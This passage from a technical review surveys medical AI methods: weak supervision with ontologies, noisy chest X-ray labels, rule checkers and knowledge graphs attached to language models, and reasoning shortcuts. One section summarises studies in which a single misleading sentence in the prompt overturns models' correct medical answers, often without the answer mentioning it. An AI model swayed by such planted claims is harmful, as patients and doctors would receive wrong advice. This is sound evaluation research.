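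### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Weak supervision means training a network on labels from several imperfect sources instead of hand-made ones. Fries, Steinberg and colleagues (2020), in *Ontology-driven weak supervision for clinical entity classification in electronic health records*, introduced Trove, which uses medical ontologies as the sources. Its main task is to find the names of diseases, chemicals and drugs in text:

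1. Each source, such as one of the vocabularies in UMLS, becomes a labelling function. It compares the text with its own list of terms and votes on each word, or abstains.
2. A label model compares the votes across many unlabelled sentences and estimates how accurate each source is.
3. It combines the votes into a probability for each word.
4. BioBERT trains on these probabilities and can learn to recognise terms that none of the vocabularies contain.

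The second step seems impossible without true labels, but it follows from simple algebra. Write the vote of source i as λ_i, which is +1 for "disease" and −1 for "not a disease", and the true answer as Y. Let a_i be the average of λ_i·Y, which equals twice the accuracy minus 1. If the sources make their errors independently, then

average of λ_i·λ_j = a_i·a_j.

The left side, written m_ij below, requires only the votes. With three sources, the equations can be solved:

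a_1 = √(m_12 · m_13 / m_23).

Suppose three sources are right 90%, 80% and 65% of the time, but nobody knows this. Sources 1 and 2 agree on 74% of words, 1 and 3 on 62%, and 2 and 3 on 59%. Subtracting the share of disagreements from the share of agreements gives m_12 = 0.48, m_13 = 0.24 and m_23 = 0.18. The formula then gives a_1 = 0.8, which is an accuracy of 90%, and the corresponding formulas recover 80% and 65% for the other two. Sources that were wrong 90%, 80% and 65% of the time would produce the same agreement rates, so the method relies on the assumption that the sources are better than chance.

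If only source 1 votes "disease", a majority vote labels the word "not disease". The label model gives "disease" a probability of 55%, assuming that both answers are equally common, because one vote from a source that is 90% accurate slightly outweighs the other two. If all three sources vote "disease", the probability is 98.5%. Majority voting is right for 88.9% of words, which is worse than source 1 alone. The label model's more probable answer is right for 90%, and its probabilities also give BioBERT information about which labels are doubtful.

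The calculation fails if the sources share errors. Suppose sources 2 and 3 are copies of one vocabulary that is right 80% of the time. They always agree, so m_23 = 1, while m_12 and m_13 are both 0.48. The estimated accuracy is then 100% for the copies and 74% for source 1. The combined labels follow the copies and are right only 80% of the time. More unlabelled text would not help, because the copies would still make the same errors.

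Ontologies do overlap a great deal. Fries and colleagues found that this mattered little with a few sources, but that performance tended to fall with more than 20. Their F1 scores were:

| Names to find | Majority vote | Label model | BioBERT trained on the label model | The same, with task-specific rules | BioBERT trained on hand-made labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 79.8 | 88.0 | 88.5 | 91.1 | 92.4 |
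| Diseases | 74.7 | 78.9 | 78.3 | 79.9 | 84.5 |
| Disorders in clinical notes | 67.8 | 68.3 | 69.1 | 76.3 | 79.6 |
| Drugs in clinical notes | 75.3 | 78.6 | 79.2 | 88.3 | 93.2 |

The first three columns of scores use only ontologies and other ready-made dictionaries. Estimating the accuracies added 4.1 points on average, and training BioBERT on the result added just 0.3. The chemical ontology ChEBI shows why the estimates matter. It finds many more chemicals, but only 65% of the words it marks are correct. Adding it lowered the majority vote's score by 1.8 points but raised the trained network's by 2.5.

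The task-specific rules helped most in clinical notes. Some encode the benchmark's annotation guidelines, such as not counting drugs the patient took in the past. Part of the nine-point gain on drugs therefore comes from matching the test set's conventions.

In one experiment relevant to domain shift, a network trained on hand-labelled notes from Boston scored 79.6 on other notes from the same collection but 71.1 on emergency notes from Stanford. Trove's label model scored 70.5 at Stanford with ontologies alone and 73.4 with ontologies and rules, although the team had written nearly all of the rules without seeing Stanford data. The Stanford test had only 20 notes, so a difference of two points is weak evidence, but applying a set of rules to its own notes costs a hospital much less than paying experts to label them.

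### Uncertain labels and the disease hierarchy

Radiologists often hedge in their reports, and CheXpert's labeller marks the hedged findings as "uncertain". Pham and colleagues combined two methods of handling these labels, one of which uses a hierarchy of findings.

Training begins with only the X-rays whose parent findings are all present, so that the network learns, for example, to recognise pneumonia among X-rays that show consolidation. Every layer except the last is then frozen, and the last layer is retrained on all the X-rays. The outputs are conditional probabilities, which the program multiplies along the path from the top of the hierarchy to each finding, so a finding can never be more probable than its parent. If the network gives lung opacity a probability of 0.8, consolidation 0.5 given opacity, and pneumonia 0.4 given consolidation, the probability of pneumonia is 0.8 × 0.5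 × 0.4 = 0.16.

The other method needs no medical knowledge. Instead of counting an uncertain finding as present (1) or absent (0), it assigns a random value from 0.55 to 0.85 in the first case, or from 0 to 0.3 in the second. Researchers call this label smoothing. The average AUROC for five findings, on 200 studies that radiologists had labelled from the images, was:

| Uncertain labels count as | Neither method | Hierarchy | Smoothing | Both |
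|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 0.858 | 0.877 | 0.871 | 0.884 |
| Present | 0.860 | 0.872 | 0.874 | 0.894 |

The hierarchy and the smoothing help by similar amounts, and their gains are roughly additive. But the baseline is low. The CheXpert team had already published a score of 0.893 on the same studies by counting uncertain labels as present, which may be higher because the team averaged several versions of its network. With a single network, the full method only matches that score. The 0.940 in the abstract of Pham and colleagues comes from averaging six different networks.

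A hierarchy can also do little about wrong labels that the labeller assigns with confidence. If the labeller misreads one sentence and marks opacity, consolidation and pneumonia as present on a clear lung, the three labels are consistent and the X-ray goes straight into the first stage of training. The hierarchy exposes an error only where labels contradict each other, as with pneumonia but no opacity. Even then, like the semantic loss, it does not identify which label is wrong.

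Hedges in clinical notes contain useful information. *Clinical Expert Uncertainty Guided Generalized Label Smoothing for Medical Noisy Label Learning* (2025) uses phrases such as "maybe" and "not excluded" to guide label smoothing, and reports a significant improvement over existing methods.

### Correcting labels with the meaning of disease names

BoMD changes labels that look wrong. Its medical knowledge comes from BlueBERT, a language model trained on biomedical abstracts and clinical notes, rather than from an ontology. BlueBERT turns the name of each finding into a vector, and findings that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors.

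An image network learns to represent each X-ray by three vectors, close to the names of its recorded findings and far from the others. BoMD then ranks all findings by their similarity to the X-ray. If every finding recorded as present ranks above every finding recorded as absent, the labels count as clean. Otherwise, BoMD looks up the ten nearest neighbours of the X-ray and replaces each label y with

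0.4y + 0.6(0.25 + 0.75ȳ),

where ȳ is the share of neighbours that have the finding. A finding that neither the X-ray nor any neighbour has stays at 0. An ordinary classifier then trains on the new labels.

If the labeller missed an effusion that eight of the ten neighbours have, BoMD raises the label from 0 to 0.51. If the labeller wrongly recorded an effusion that only one neighbour has, BoMD lowers the label from 1 to 0.60. A label that starts at 1 never falls below 0.55, so BoMD weakens a false finding but does not delete it.

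BoMD cannot correct a mistake that the labeller repeats across similar patients. For example, the labeller may wrongly mark a patient with a chest drain and a fully expanded lung as having a pneumothorax. The nearest neighbours are other patients with drains, and if the labeller made the same mistake with all of them, ȳ is 1 and the wrong label stays at 1. If the labeller got one such patient right, BoMD would raise that correct label from 0 to 0.6. Yang and Ren's effective-label theorem suggested that outside knowledge should help most against systematic errors, but neighbours labelled by the same program are not outside knowledge. A written rule has the same limitation, since "a chest drain suggests pneumothorax" is medically reasonable but would confirm every one of these errors.

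With real label noise, BoMD outperformed the methods it was compared with. Trained on ChestX-ray14, it reached an AUROC of 89.6% on OpenI, a collection from Indiana, and 86.5% on PadChest, from Spain. The best competitor, NVUM, reached 88.2% and 85.5%. When trained on CheXpert, BoMD led by 2.8 points on OpenI and 1.1 on PadChest.

Chen and colleagues also tested BoMD with random vectors in place of BlueBERT's, and its AUROC on OpenI fell from 89.5% to 87.0%, below NVUM's. General-purpose word vectors did little better, at 87.6%. BoMD's lead therefore seems to depend on the medical text BlueBERT was trained on.

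These test labels are treated as clean because people assigned them, but Fytas and colleagues note in their overview of the collections that people labelled OpenI from the reports. A method that reproduced the reports' errors would not score lower on OpenI for doing so. The exception is a set of 1,962 X-rays from ChestX-ray14 that at least three radiologists relabelled from the images. On this set, BoMD's AUROC was 87.9% for masses and nodules, against 85.5% for the best competitor. For pneumothorax it was 89.7%, only 0.6 points above the best competitor and 2.7 above ordinary training.

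### Methods that use no medical knowledge

Any gain from an ontology has to be measured against general techniques for noisy labels. In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) compared ten of these techniques with ordinary training on seven medical image datasets. Three of the datasets contain real label errors, and in the other four the researchers corrupted clean labels. For random noise, they replaced labels regardless of the image. For image-dependent noise, they chose wrong labels that a trained network scored as plausible for that image.

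Two of the methods show the pattern. Co-teaching trains two networks side by side, and each selects the images with the lowest loss for the other to learn from, because networks tend to fit correct labels before they memorise wrong ones. SCE keeps all the images but changes the loss so that wrong labels have less influence. The table gives the accuracy at the end of training:

| Method | Bowel tissue, 50% random noise | Bowel tissue, 50% image-dependent noise | Retina, DRTiD | Retina, Kaggle DR+ | Chest X-rays, CheXpert |
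|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.3% | 56.5% | 46.4% | 65.6% | 37.1% |
| Co-teaching | 82.8% | 86.5% | 38.3% | 62.4% | 35.3% |
| SCE | 58.8% | 56.2% | 56.0% | 65.9% | 40.5% |

Co-teaching gains 30 points on the artificial noise but loses points on all three collections with real noise. Ma and colleagues attribute this to rare classes. A network learns rare diseases slowly, so correct labels for them also have a high loss, and the method discards them. On skin images with 20% noise, it discarded every correctly labelled image of two classes early in training and then never recognised either class. DivideMix, which also selects images by their loss, does even worse on CheXpert, at 21.2%. It also scored well below ordinary classifiers in BoMD's comparison.

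Random noise is an easy test. When ordinary training on the tissue images stops at the highest accuracy on a noisy validation set, the network reaches 93.0% with 50% random noise, but 76.3% with the same amount of image-dependent noise. This fits the earlier result that random flips do little harm when there are enough images, whereas plausible errors concentrate on the same images.

*Architectural Robustness to Label Noise Using Variational Quantum Circuits* (2026) describes a different method with the same limit. Its classifier can express only functions that vary smoothly, which makes random label flips hard to memorise. With 50% random noise, it reaches 89.8% on a tissue collection of the same name, compared with 58.0% for the best baseline. The paper claims no advantage under image-dependent noise, because those errors follow the gradual transitions between classes and the classifier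 can learn them. The baseline's 58.0% looks low beside the 93.0% that ordinary training reached with a well-chosen stopping point, so part of the lead may come from when the baselines stopped training.

Another approach learns relations between findings from the noisy labels themselves. *Holistic Label Correction for Noisy Multi-Label Classification* (Xia, 2023) proves that using such relations raises the chance of recovering the correct set of labels. This approach needs no ontology, but if a labelling program reported pneumothorax for every image with a drain, the method would learn that the two belong together. An ontology written before the images were labelled cannot pick up that error from the labels.

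We cannot tell from the benchmark whether using medical knowledge gives better results. Ma and colleagues left out methods designed for medical images because the code was not public. They also used only the CheXpert X-rays with a single finding, and their 40.5% accuracy cannot be compared with the AUROC of BoMD or of Pham and colleagues' network.

### Experiments that vary the noise rate

The direct test of the robustness claim is to corrupt more and more labels and see whether a model loses less accuracy with medical knowledge than without it. We found no such experiment with a clinical ontology or clinical rules. The three we did find all flip labels at random. Two use medical images and knowledge from a language model, and the third uses handwritten digits and a logical rule.

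The clearest result comes from a digit experiment in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), in which the network sees two digits and the label gives only their sum. DeepProbLog is given the rule of addition, so its network only has to recognise single digits. One version of the program also allows for random labels and estimates how common they are. With 60% of the training labels replaced by random numbers, this version was 94.1% accurate, while an ordinary network fell to 52.7%. With 80% replaced, the figures were 73.2% and 8.8%. Without the allowance for noise, DeepProbLog still tolerated noise better than the ordinary network, but its accuracy dropped noticeably once more than half the labels were wrong. The experiment did not include an ordinary network that allowed for noise, so it does not show how much of the tolerance depends on the rule. Clinical rules,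 unlike addition, can also be wrong. *Learning from Noisy Crowd Labels with Logics* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reports that rules also help with real errors by crowd workers, in two text tasks outside medicine.

For BoMD, Chen and colleagues added the manually labelled part of PadChest to ChestX-ray14 and flipped labels only in that part, which makes up roughly a fifth of the combined training set. They varied the share of these X-rays affected and the probability that each label on them flips. The AUROC on OpenI was:

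| X-rays affected | Flip probability | Ordinary training | NVUM | BoMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85.7% | 87.9% | 89.8% |
| 20% | 20% | 84.0% | 85.3% | 88.0% |
| 20% | 60% | 79.6% | 81.4% | 84.6% |
| 40% | 40% | 78.5% | 80.6% | 81.9% |
| 60% | 20% | 77.1% | 78.5% | 82.2% |
| 60% | 60% | 72.4% | 76.9% | 74.1% |

BoMD's lead over NVUM grows from 1.9 points to more than 3 when 20% of the X-rays are affected, so it loses less than NVUM under moderate noise. At the highest noise level, however, BoMD has lost 15.7 points, more than ordinary training (13.3) or NVUM (11.0). Chen and colleagues attribute this to relabelling mistakes and argue that real labelling programs make far fewer errors. They tested random vectors only on the original labels, not at different noise rates. The table therefore compares whole methods, and BlueBERT's contribution to noise tolerance remains unknown.

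The other medical experiment is by Tran and Shen (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Distillation for Prompt Tuning Biomedical Vision-Language Models*. They adapt a pretrained model to a new task with 16 labelled images per class, keeping the model frozen and training only the wording of its prompts, as vectors. A text encoder measures how similar the class descriptions are, and the training targets shift some probability towards similar classes, for example from benign to malignant tumours. The baseline, BiomedCoOp, treats all wrong classes alike. Average accuracy over eleven collections was:

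| Wrong labels per class, out of 16 | BiomedCoOp | Tran and Shen |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71.6% | 72.1% |
| 8 | 69.5% | 69.8% |
| 12 | 67.5% | 68.5% |
| 16 | 65.7% | 66.8% |

The advantage is about half a point with few wrong labels and one point with many. On retinal images, the method did worse than BiomedCoOp at all four noise levels. The method also adds a second training loss for small image patches, and the noise experiment did not test the method without the class similarities. If Tran and Shen kept the settings from their main experiments, the similarities had a weight of only 0.05 on breast ultrasound, where the method gained five points with 16 wrong labels, and 0.70 on retinal images, where it lost two.

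Both methods classify about two thirds of the images correctly even when every training label is wrong. Most of that accuracy must come from the frozen model's pretraining, which the flipped labels could not affect.

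## Knowledge graphs and guidelines attached to language models

A large language model has already learned a lot of medicine from its training text, so an ontology or guideline helps only if it adds something the model lacks or fails to use. Without retraining the model, developers can put graph facts into the prompt or check the answer with a program. They can also run the guideline's logic in separate software, or train the model on reasoning that follows explicit rules. Of these methods, only a check that can reject answers can reliably block one that breaks a rule, since a model can still ignore a rule in its prompt.

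### One prescription from question to rule check

Suppose a doctor asks which antibiotic to give a woman with a bladder infection. She takes spironolactone for heart failure, and her potassium is 5.4 mmol/L, slightly too high. Trimethoprim, a common choice, can raise potassium further, and very high potassium can stop the heart. A system with a knowledge graph and a rule checker would work like this:

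1. A program finds the medical terms in the question and links them to nodes in the graph. KG-RAG, a system covered in *Semantic Reasoning in Medicine* (2026), does this for disease names with a graph called SPOKE.
2. The program collects paths that start at these nodes, such as "bladder infection, treated with, trimethoprim" and "trimethoprim, can cause, high potassium".
3. It adds the paths to the prompt as sentences, and the model drafts an answer. Suppose the model still recommends trimethoprim.
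4. A second program extracts the drug names from the draft and applies rules such as "if potassium is above 5.0, do not add a drug that raises it". The draft breaks this rule, so the program sends it back with the reason.
5. The model now recommends nitrofurantoin, which passes. Nitrofurantoin is unsuitable for patients with poor kidney function, but the checker knows this only if someone has written a rule for it.

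In *Neurosymbolic Alignment for Physiologically-Safe Clinical Language Models*, Abdullah, Cambria and Živković (2026) tested a loop that checks and corrects a model's answers, using 500 invented patient scenarios. With a small model of 7 billion parameters, the share of answers that passed a checker based on DrugBank, a drug database, rose from 54.6% to 83.7%. About one answer in six still broke a rule after up to three corrections, even though the loop used the same checker that scored the answers.

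Physicians also read 100 answers from each of six systems without knowing which system produced each one. They found physiologically impossible statements in 23.7% of the plain model's answers and in 9.8% of those from a similar loop. This is better evidence that checking helps, because the physicians did not use the checker's rules.

### Running the guideline outside the model

Some guidelines are exact enough to run as a program. The Tokyo Guidelines for acute cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gallbladder, grade a case as severe if an organ is failing. Otherwise, the case is moderate if the white-cell count exceeds 18,000 per microlitre or symptoms have lasted more than 72 hours. A language model then only has to find these details in the notes, and the program does the grading. The program applies the 72-hour limit every time, but it can misgrade a patient if the model works out the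 wrong duration from a phrase such as "since Sunday".

Writing such programs is slow. The systematic review *Neuro-symbolic LLM Integration in Clinical Medicine* (Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues, 2026) describes a cancer-staging system whose rules took experts 18 months to encode.

### Training on rules and graph scores

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *NeRD*, train a model to explain its diagnoses of skin images in a few sentences. Each training image comes with annotations of visible findings, such as a typical or atypical pigment network. The method has four steps:

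1. A network learns logical rules about pairs of findings, such as "a and not b", and the program assigns each rule to a diagnosis.
2. For each training image, the program keeps the rules for the correct diagnosis that the annotations satisfy. It merges them and removes repetition. If a rule requires "exudate or redness" and the image shows only redness, only redness stays.
3. The program turns the remaining findings into a short explanation that ends with the diagnosis.
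4. Qwen3-VL-8B, a language model that also reads images, trains on these explanations.

NeRD learns its rules from the annotations and diagnoses in the training set, not from an ontology, although the paper calls the explanations "ontology-grounded". If the melanomas in that set happened to share a harmless feature, NeRD could turn that feature into a rule, because it lacks the outside information that a network needs to reject a confounder such as the scanner tag.

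On the 395 test images from Derm7pt, NeRD had an accuracy of 80.8%, compared with 81.8% for an ordinary image network. On 644 images from Fitzpatrick17k, NeRD reached 88.7% and the ordinary network 88.0%. Each difference is four images, although NeRD's F1 score was five to seven points higher. The test images came from the same collections as the training images, so these results do not measure robustness to domain shift.

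The NeRD team also corrected every wrong finding in the explanations for 73 misdiagnosed Derm7pt images and had the model diagnose the images again. Accuracy rose by five points, which means only 20 of the 73 diagnoses became correct. In the other cases, either the listed findings were not enough for the right diagnosis or the model did not follow them.

Abdullah and colleagues' main proposal uses the graph during training instead of at prediction time. The model writes eight answers to each question, and a graph network scores each one by

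s = S_hom · σ(S_path) · (1 − P_int).

S_hom measures whether the answer keeps values such as potassium within safe limits. σ(S_path), also between 0 and 1, measures how plausible the links between the answer's concepts are. P_int depends on the severity of the worst drug interaction. With made-up values, trimethoprim might score 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.14 and nitrofurantoin 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81. The model is then trained to prefer the higher-scoring answer.

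After five rounds, 86.4% of answers passed the DrugBank checker, compared with 65.2% for a model trained in a similar way on human preferences. Abdullah and colleagues then made the questions harder to read by adding ambiguous abbreviations, reordering the text and removing some laboratory values and other details. On the graph network's own safety score, their model fell by 6.6 points, the model without graph training by 6.9 and a model that retrieved text by 9.4. Graph training therefore made the answers safer by this measure, but hardly more stable.

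### What the 21 reviewed studies tested

Gorenshtein and colleagues screened 2,934 records and found 21 peer-reviewed studies in which a language model worked with a graph, an ontology or a rule engine while answering. They sort the systems by how much power the symbolic part has over the output:

| Pattern | In the antibiotic example | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Structured output | The model turns the notes into graph facts, and no rule checks them | 9% |
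| Rule-guided generation | The potassium rule is in the prompt | 16% |
| Knowledge retrieval | The graph paths are in the prompt | 26% |
| Iterative validation | A program rejects drafts that break the rule | 40% |

The review concludes that gains grow with the power of the symbolic part. The evidence for this is weak, because only 14 studies reported a usable comparison, each with its own task, measure and baseline. The ranges also overlap widely, with gains of 3% to 82% for rules in the prompt and 5% to 61% for iterative validation. In the best-known case, a system that checks sleep diagnoses with a logic program scored 99.5%, compared with 82.6% for GPT-3.5. But the review lists Llama 3 8B as the system's own language model, so the comparison changes the language model as well as the rules.

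Nine of the 21 studies used an independent data set for external validation. The review does not count robustness tests or report how much accuracy changed on the external data, and none of the studies in its table is prospective. By its count, eight studies described knowledge that lagged behind current evidence, and seven had trouble linking text to the graph. One system, for instance, could not link "liver gunk" to any concept. In six studies, false statements such as "sepsis caused by exercise" got past the symbolic part.

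The review also contradicts itself. All 21 studies have a high risk of bias according to the text, but 15 have a low risk according to the table. The largest gain is 125.6% in the text and 226% in the table.

### The gallbladder study

In *Performance Comparison of a Neuro-Symbolic Large Language Model System Versus Human Experts*, Ekingen and Ucdal (2026) gave 30 written multiple-choice cases to a language model system that included the 2018 Tokyo Guidelines, and to ten doctors from each of three specialties in Turkey. The system answered 96.7% correctly. Surgeons averaged 82.3%, gastroenterologists 78.7% and emergency physicians 71.0%.

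An expert panel set the correct answers using the same guidelines, and one panel member had also checked the system's rules. The doctors were not allowed to look anything up. As Ekingen and Ucdal acknowledge, the scores measure adherence to the guidelines rather than general clinical skill. The scores are also not evidence of robustness, because the system was tested only on tidy written cases that matched its rules.

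The study did not compare the system with a language model that lacked the guidelines, and it can't separate the effect of the rule engine from that of the prompt. The system combined GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash, both with the guideline criteria in their prompts. Both models gave the same answer in 27 cases, and that answer was correct every time. The arbitration step, which includes the rule check, can therefore account for at most two of the 29 correct answers. The rule check did reject two drafts that broke the guidelines, one of which recommended immediate surgery for an unstable patient.

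Ekingen and Ucdal report one wrong answer in total, but their breakdown by disease shows two, in different categories.

### Irrelevant passages

Retrieval often returns passages that are related to the question but don't answer it. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, Wang and Chen (2025) retested GPT-5 on questions it had answered wrongly. It got 79% of them right when given the abstract that contained the answer, 23% when given the three closest other abstracts from PubMed, and 10% when given random abstracts. Because GPT-5 had already failed these questions, the experiment cannot show how often irrelevant text turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

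Retrieval can lower accuracy in smaller models. In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) tested five openly available models with up to 72 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 82.8% on three multiple-choice tests without retrieval and between 77.3% and 80.9% with it, depending on the source of the retrieved text. On open-ended questions, retrieval usually changed scores by no more than two points, and posts from Yahoo Answers worked about as well as medical textbooks.

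Other studies are more favourable. *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026) reports clear gains on questions from the US medical licensing exam, particularly for models specialised in medicine. In *MedKGent* (2025), graph facts improved the results of all five models tested, including GPT-4 Turbo and DeepSeek-V3, on seven sets of medical questions. *Linking Knowledge to Care* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a graph to help a model choose follow-up questions for patients, and recall was 5% to 8% higher than with earlier methods. These gains were measured on ordinary benchmarks, so they do not show how the models perform when the retrieved knowledge is wrong.

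### Outdated guidelines and guidelines from another country

In a Google study, *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) tested how outdated guidelines affect a model's answers. They generated patient cases from BMJ Best Practice, a clinical reference work. A language model calibrated against physicians' ratings judged whether each answer matched the recommendation or an equally appropriate alternative.

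Without any guideline, seven Gemini models averaged 70.9% on 630 cases for which the recommendation had recently changed. The updated guideline raised the average by 15 points, but with the old edition every model scored lower than it had with no guideline. The cases were chosen because the advice had changed, so an old guideline may still help with other patients.

Language models are less reliable when they search for the current guideline than when they are given it. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, wrote 721 questions about differences between old and new guidelines. One set of search tools raised GPT-5's accuracy on current advice from 79.7% to 85.3%, but another lowered it to 76.6%. In one failure that Guan and colleagues examined, the tools found the right guideline but the model still answered wrongly. They attribute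 the error to conflicting web pages that the tools also retrieved.

Bergamaschi and colleagues also come closest to testing domain shift. They wrote US and international versions of 731 cases where the two editions of the reference work disagree. Without a guideline, the models scored 11.1 points lower on the international versions, and providing the matching guideline narrowed that gap to 5.4 points. Giving the models the other region's edition sharply lowered accuracy on both versions.

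Attached knowledge therefore helped in a new setting where the patients were much the same but the correct answers differed, because the guideline supplied the new answers. This is an advantage over a network that would need retraining to learn local rules, but a guideline does not help a model that misreads an X-ray from a new scanner.

### False statements in the prompt

A single false sentence can harm a model's answers more than an old guideline. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) added misleading claims to 10,932 medical questions and tested 11 model configurations. Average accuracy fell from 71.1% on the original questions to 38.0% after one sentence in favour of a wrong answer was added. Claims presented as official guidance were the most effective, overturning 69.5% of previously correct answers.

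Models that did better on the original questions were not reliably harder to mislead. With high reasoning effort, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 83.5% to 29.9%, and it abandoned 65.0% of its correct answers. GPT-5.4 started slightly lower, at 81.3%, but abandoned only 36.1%.

The attack is harsher than normal retrieval because a language model wrote each sentence to support a particular wrong option. When the prompt also contained a true statement for the correct option and false ones for all the others, average accuracy was 70.5%. The models still changed 18.7% of their correct answers to wrong ones, but gains on other questions offset these losses. Part of the measured damage may also come from flawed questions, since clinical reviewers judged the original answer still correct after the addition in only 84.3% of the items they checked.

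A doctor may not notice that a false source changed a language model's answer. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, found that models mentioned the misleading claim in 81% to 98% of their reasoning traces but in only 7% to 90% of the answers that users see. In *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), misleading evidence added to the case also lowered diagnostic accuracy by up to 26.7 points.

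A rule checker could catch some of these errors. If a retrieved page wrongly states that trimethoprim lowers potassium, a checker with its own rules would still reject the drug. But if the checker and the prompt both draw on the same graph, a false link in it can lead the model to a wrong answer and the checker to approve that answer.

### Missing and false links in the graph

A missing link in the graph affects retrieval and checking differently. If the graph does not connect trimethoprim with high potassium, a model that retrieves from it has to rely on what it learned in training and may still choose correctly. A checker that uses the same graph approves a dangerous draft, and the doctor sees an answer that has passed a safety check.

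Few studies of medical systems have damaged the graph on purpose. *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (2025) used UMLS to check language models' answers. The checks became less accurate when the researchers deleted 20% of the nodes at random or added 20% false links. In *GraphMed-LT* (2025), a system for conversations with patients, the researchers corrupted 20% of the facts in different ways. Wrong relations between concepts did the most harm. Irrelevant retrieved facts did the least, which the paper attributes to the system keeping them separate from what the patient reported.

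Outside medicine, *Divide by Question, Conquer by Agent* (2025) found that accuracy fell steadily as more of the links supporting the answers were missing. *MissDiag* (2026) warns that such a drop is hard to interpret because it combines the effects of the missing evidence, the system's response to it, and the scoring method. For example, a system that replies "not enough information" may lose as many points as one that makes up a drug.

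Abdullah and colleagues' model was 76.1% accurate on medical questions when its training graph contained the relations needed for the answer, and 72.8% when it did not. The small difference suggests that the model learned more than a list of facts, although the two groups of questions may differ in difficulty. In the safety scenarios, gaps in the graph were the largest source of remaining errors, and two thirds of these were in oncology, where treatments change quickly.

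### Newer models and evidence from clinics

Relevant guideline excerpts still help recent models. In Bergamaschi and colleagues' comparison on 3,200 cases covering diagnosis, tests, treatment and complications, the newest model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 83.1% without a guideline and 96.2% with the relevant excerpt. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored 71.6% without a guideline. As in the gallbladder study, however, the answer key came from the same text as the excerpt. The comparison also covers only Google's faster and smaller models, so it does not show how much the largest models of late 2026 would gain.

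The benefit depends on finding the right guideline and the right part of it. When Gemini 3.8 Flash could choose up to five titles from a list of 354, it included the correct one in 97.3% of treatment cases but only 56.1% of cases that asked for possible diagnoses. A doctor who doesn't yet know the cause of a fever often can't tell which guideline to look up either. Full guidelines helped less than short excerpts, and web search added only 0.8 points on average across the seven models.

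Bergamaschi and colleagues also asked nine primary care physicians to write plans for 200 cases and revise them after seeing a recommendation from Gemini 3 Flash. Adherence rose from 50.5% to 70.0%. The model used web search rather than an attached guideline. No control group revised its plans without AI, so some of the improvement could have come from taking a second look.

Searches found no prospective clinical trial that isolates the effect of an attached graph or rule checker. The closest evidence comes from two studies of an AI system in primary care, which Bergamaschi and colleagues describe in their survey. The first reported fewer diagnostic and treatment errors. In the later trial, which randomised groups rather than individual patients, essentially the same system improved documentation and treatment plans but did not significantly reduce treatment failures within 14 days.

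## When correct rules are satisfied by wrong concepts

A rule checker can approve a dangerous prescription if it receives wrong facts. Neuro-symbolic image models have the same weakness, because a network has to identify the findings in an image before any rule can apply. If the training data contain diagnoses but no labelled findings, training does not force the network's concept of each finding to match the real one. The network can then give correct diagnoses and satisfy a true rule on every training image, yet fail on new patients. This is the strongest theoretical objection to the claim that rules make models robust, since it holds even with perfect rules, clean labels and unlimited data.

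Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, define the problem for models with two parts. A network gives each combination of concepts c a probability p(c | x) for the image x, and a fixed rule K derives the label from the concepts. If each combination leads to one label, the probability of a label y is

p(y | x; K) = Σ p(c | x), summed over all c from which K derives y.

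Training raises the probability of the correct labels. A reasoning shortcut is a way of predicting concepts that maximizes this probability on the training set but doesn't match the true concepts. Longer training can't remove it, because the loss is already at its minimum.

### Digit sums with the wrong digits

Suppose a network reads two handwritten digits, one at a time, and the label gives only their sum. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview of the subject, use a training set with two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. The network could learn to read every digit correctly, but it could also learn this:

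| Digit in the image | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit the network reads | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The model then computes 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Both labels are right, and the rule of addition holds exactly. For a new pair, 5 + 3, it computes 6 + 1 = 7 instead of 8.

Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 ways of assigning values to the four digits fit the training set, but only one is correct. More images of the same two sums would not rule out any of the others. Adding the sum 5 + 3 = 8 reduces the 60 to six. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 as well leaves only the correct one, because the network must then read 5 as 5, and the other sums fix 4, 3 and 2.

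### Swapped lesions in a retinal photograph

A hypothetical clinic refers a patient if the photograph shows a haemorrhage or an exudate, and a network learns to recognise both lesions from referral decisions alone. If the network swaps the two labels, all its referrals are still correct. No training image can reveal the swap, because the rule gives the same decision for either lesion.

The swap does no harm while the rule stays the same, even at another hospital. Marconato and colleagues write in their overview that shortcuts are not an issue if users need only accurate labels that obey the rules. But the swap can cause errors when the concepts are reused with a different rule. If a second clinic sees patients with haemorrhages within a week and those with only exudates within a month, the network gives a patient with haemorrhages the later appointment. The standard example in this literature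 is a car that confuses pedestrians with red lights, both of which mean "stop". If an ambulance used the same concepts with a rule that lets it cross red lights in an emergency, it would drive at pedestrians.

A different shortcut causes failures even when the rule is unchanged. Suppose every patient with exudates at the training hospital also has haemorrhages. The network can then ignore exudates. At a new hospital, patients with exudates alone would be sent home, although the rule is true there and the haemorrhage detector works perfectly. A monitor that counts broken rules would not detect these errors.

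### What determines the number of shortcuts

Write g for a true combination of concepts, α(g) for the combination that the network reports, and β for the rule that turns concepts into a label. Marconato and colleagues count the assignments α for which

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data.

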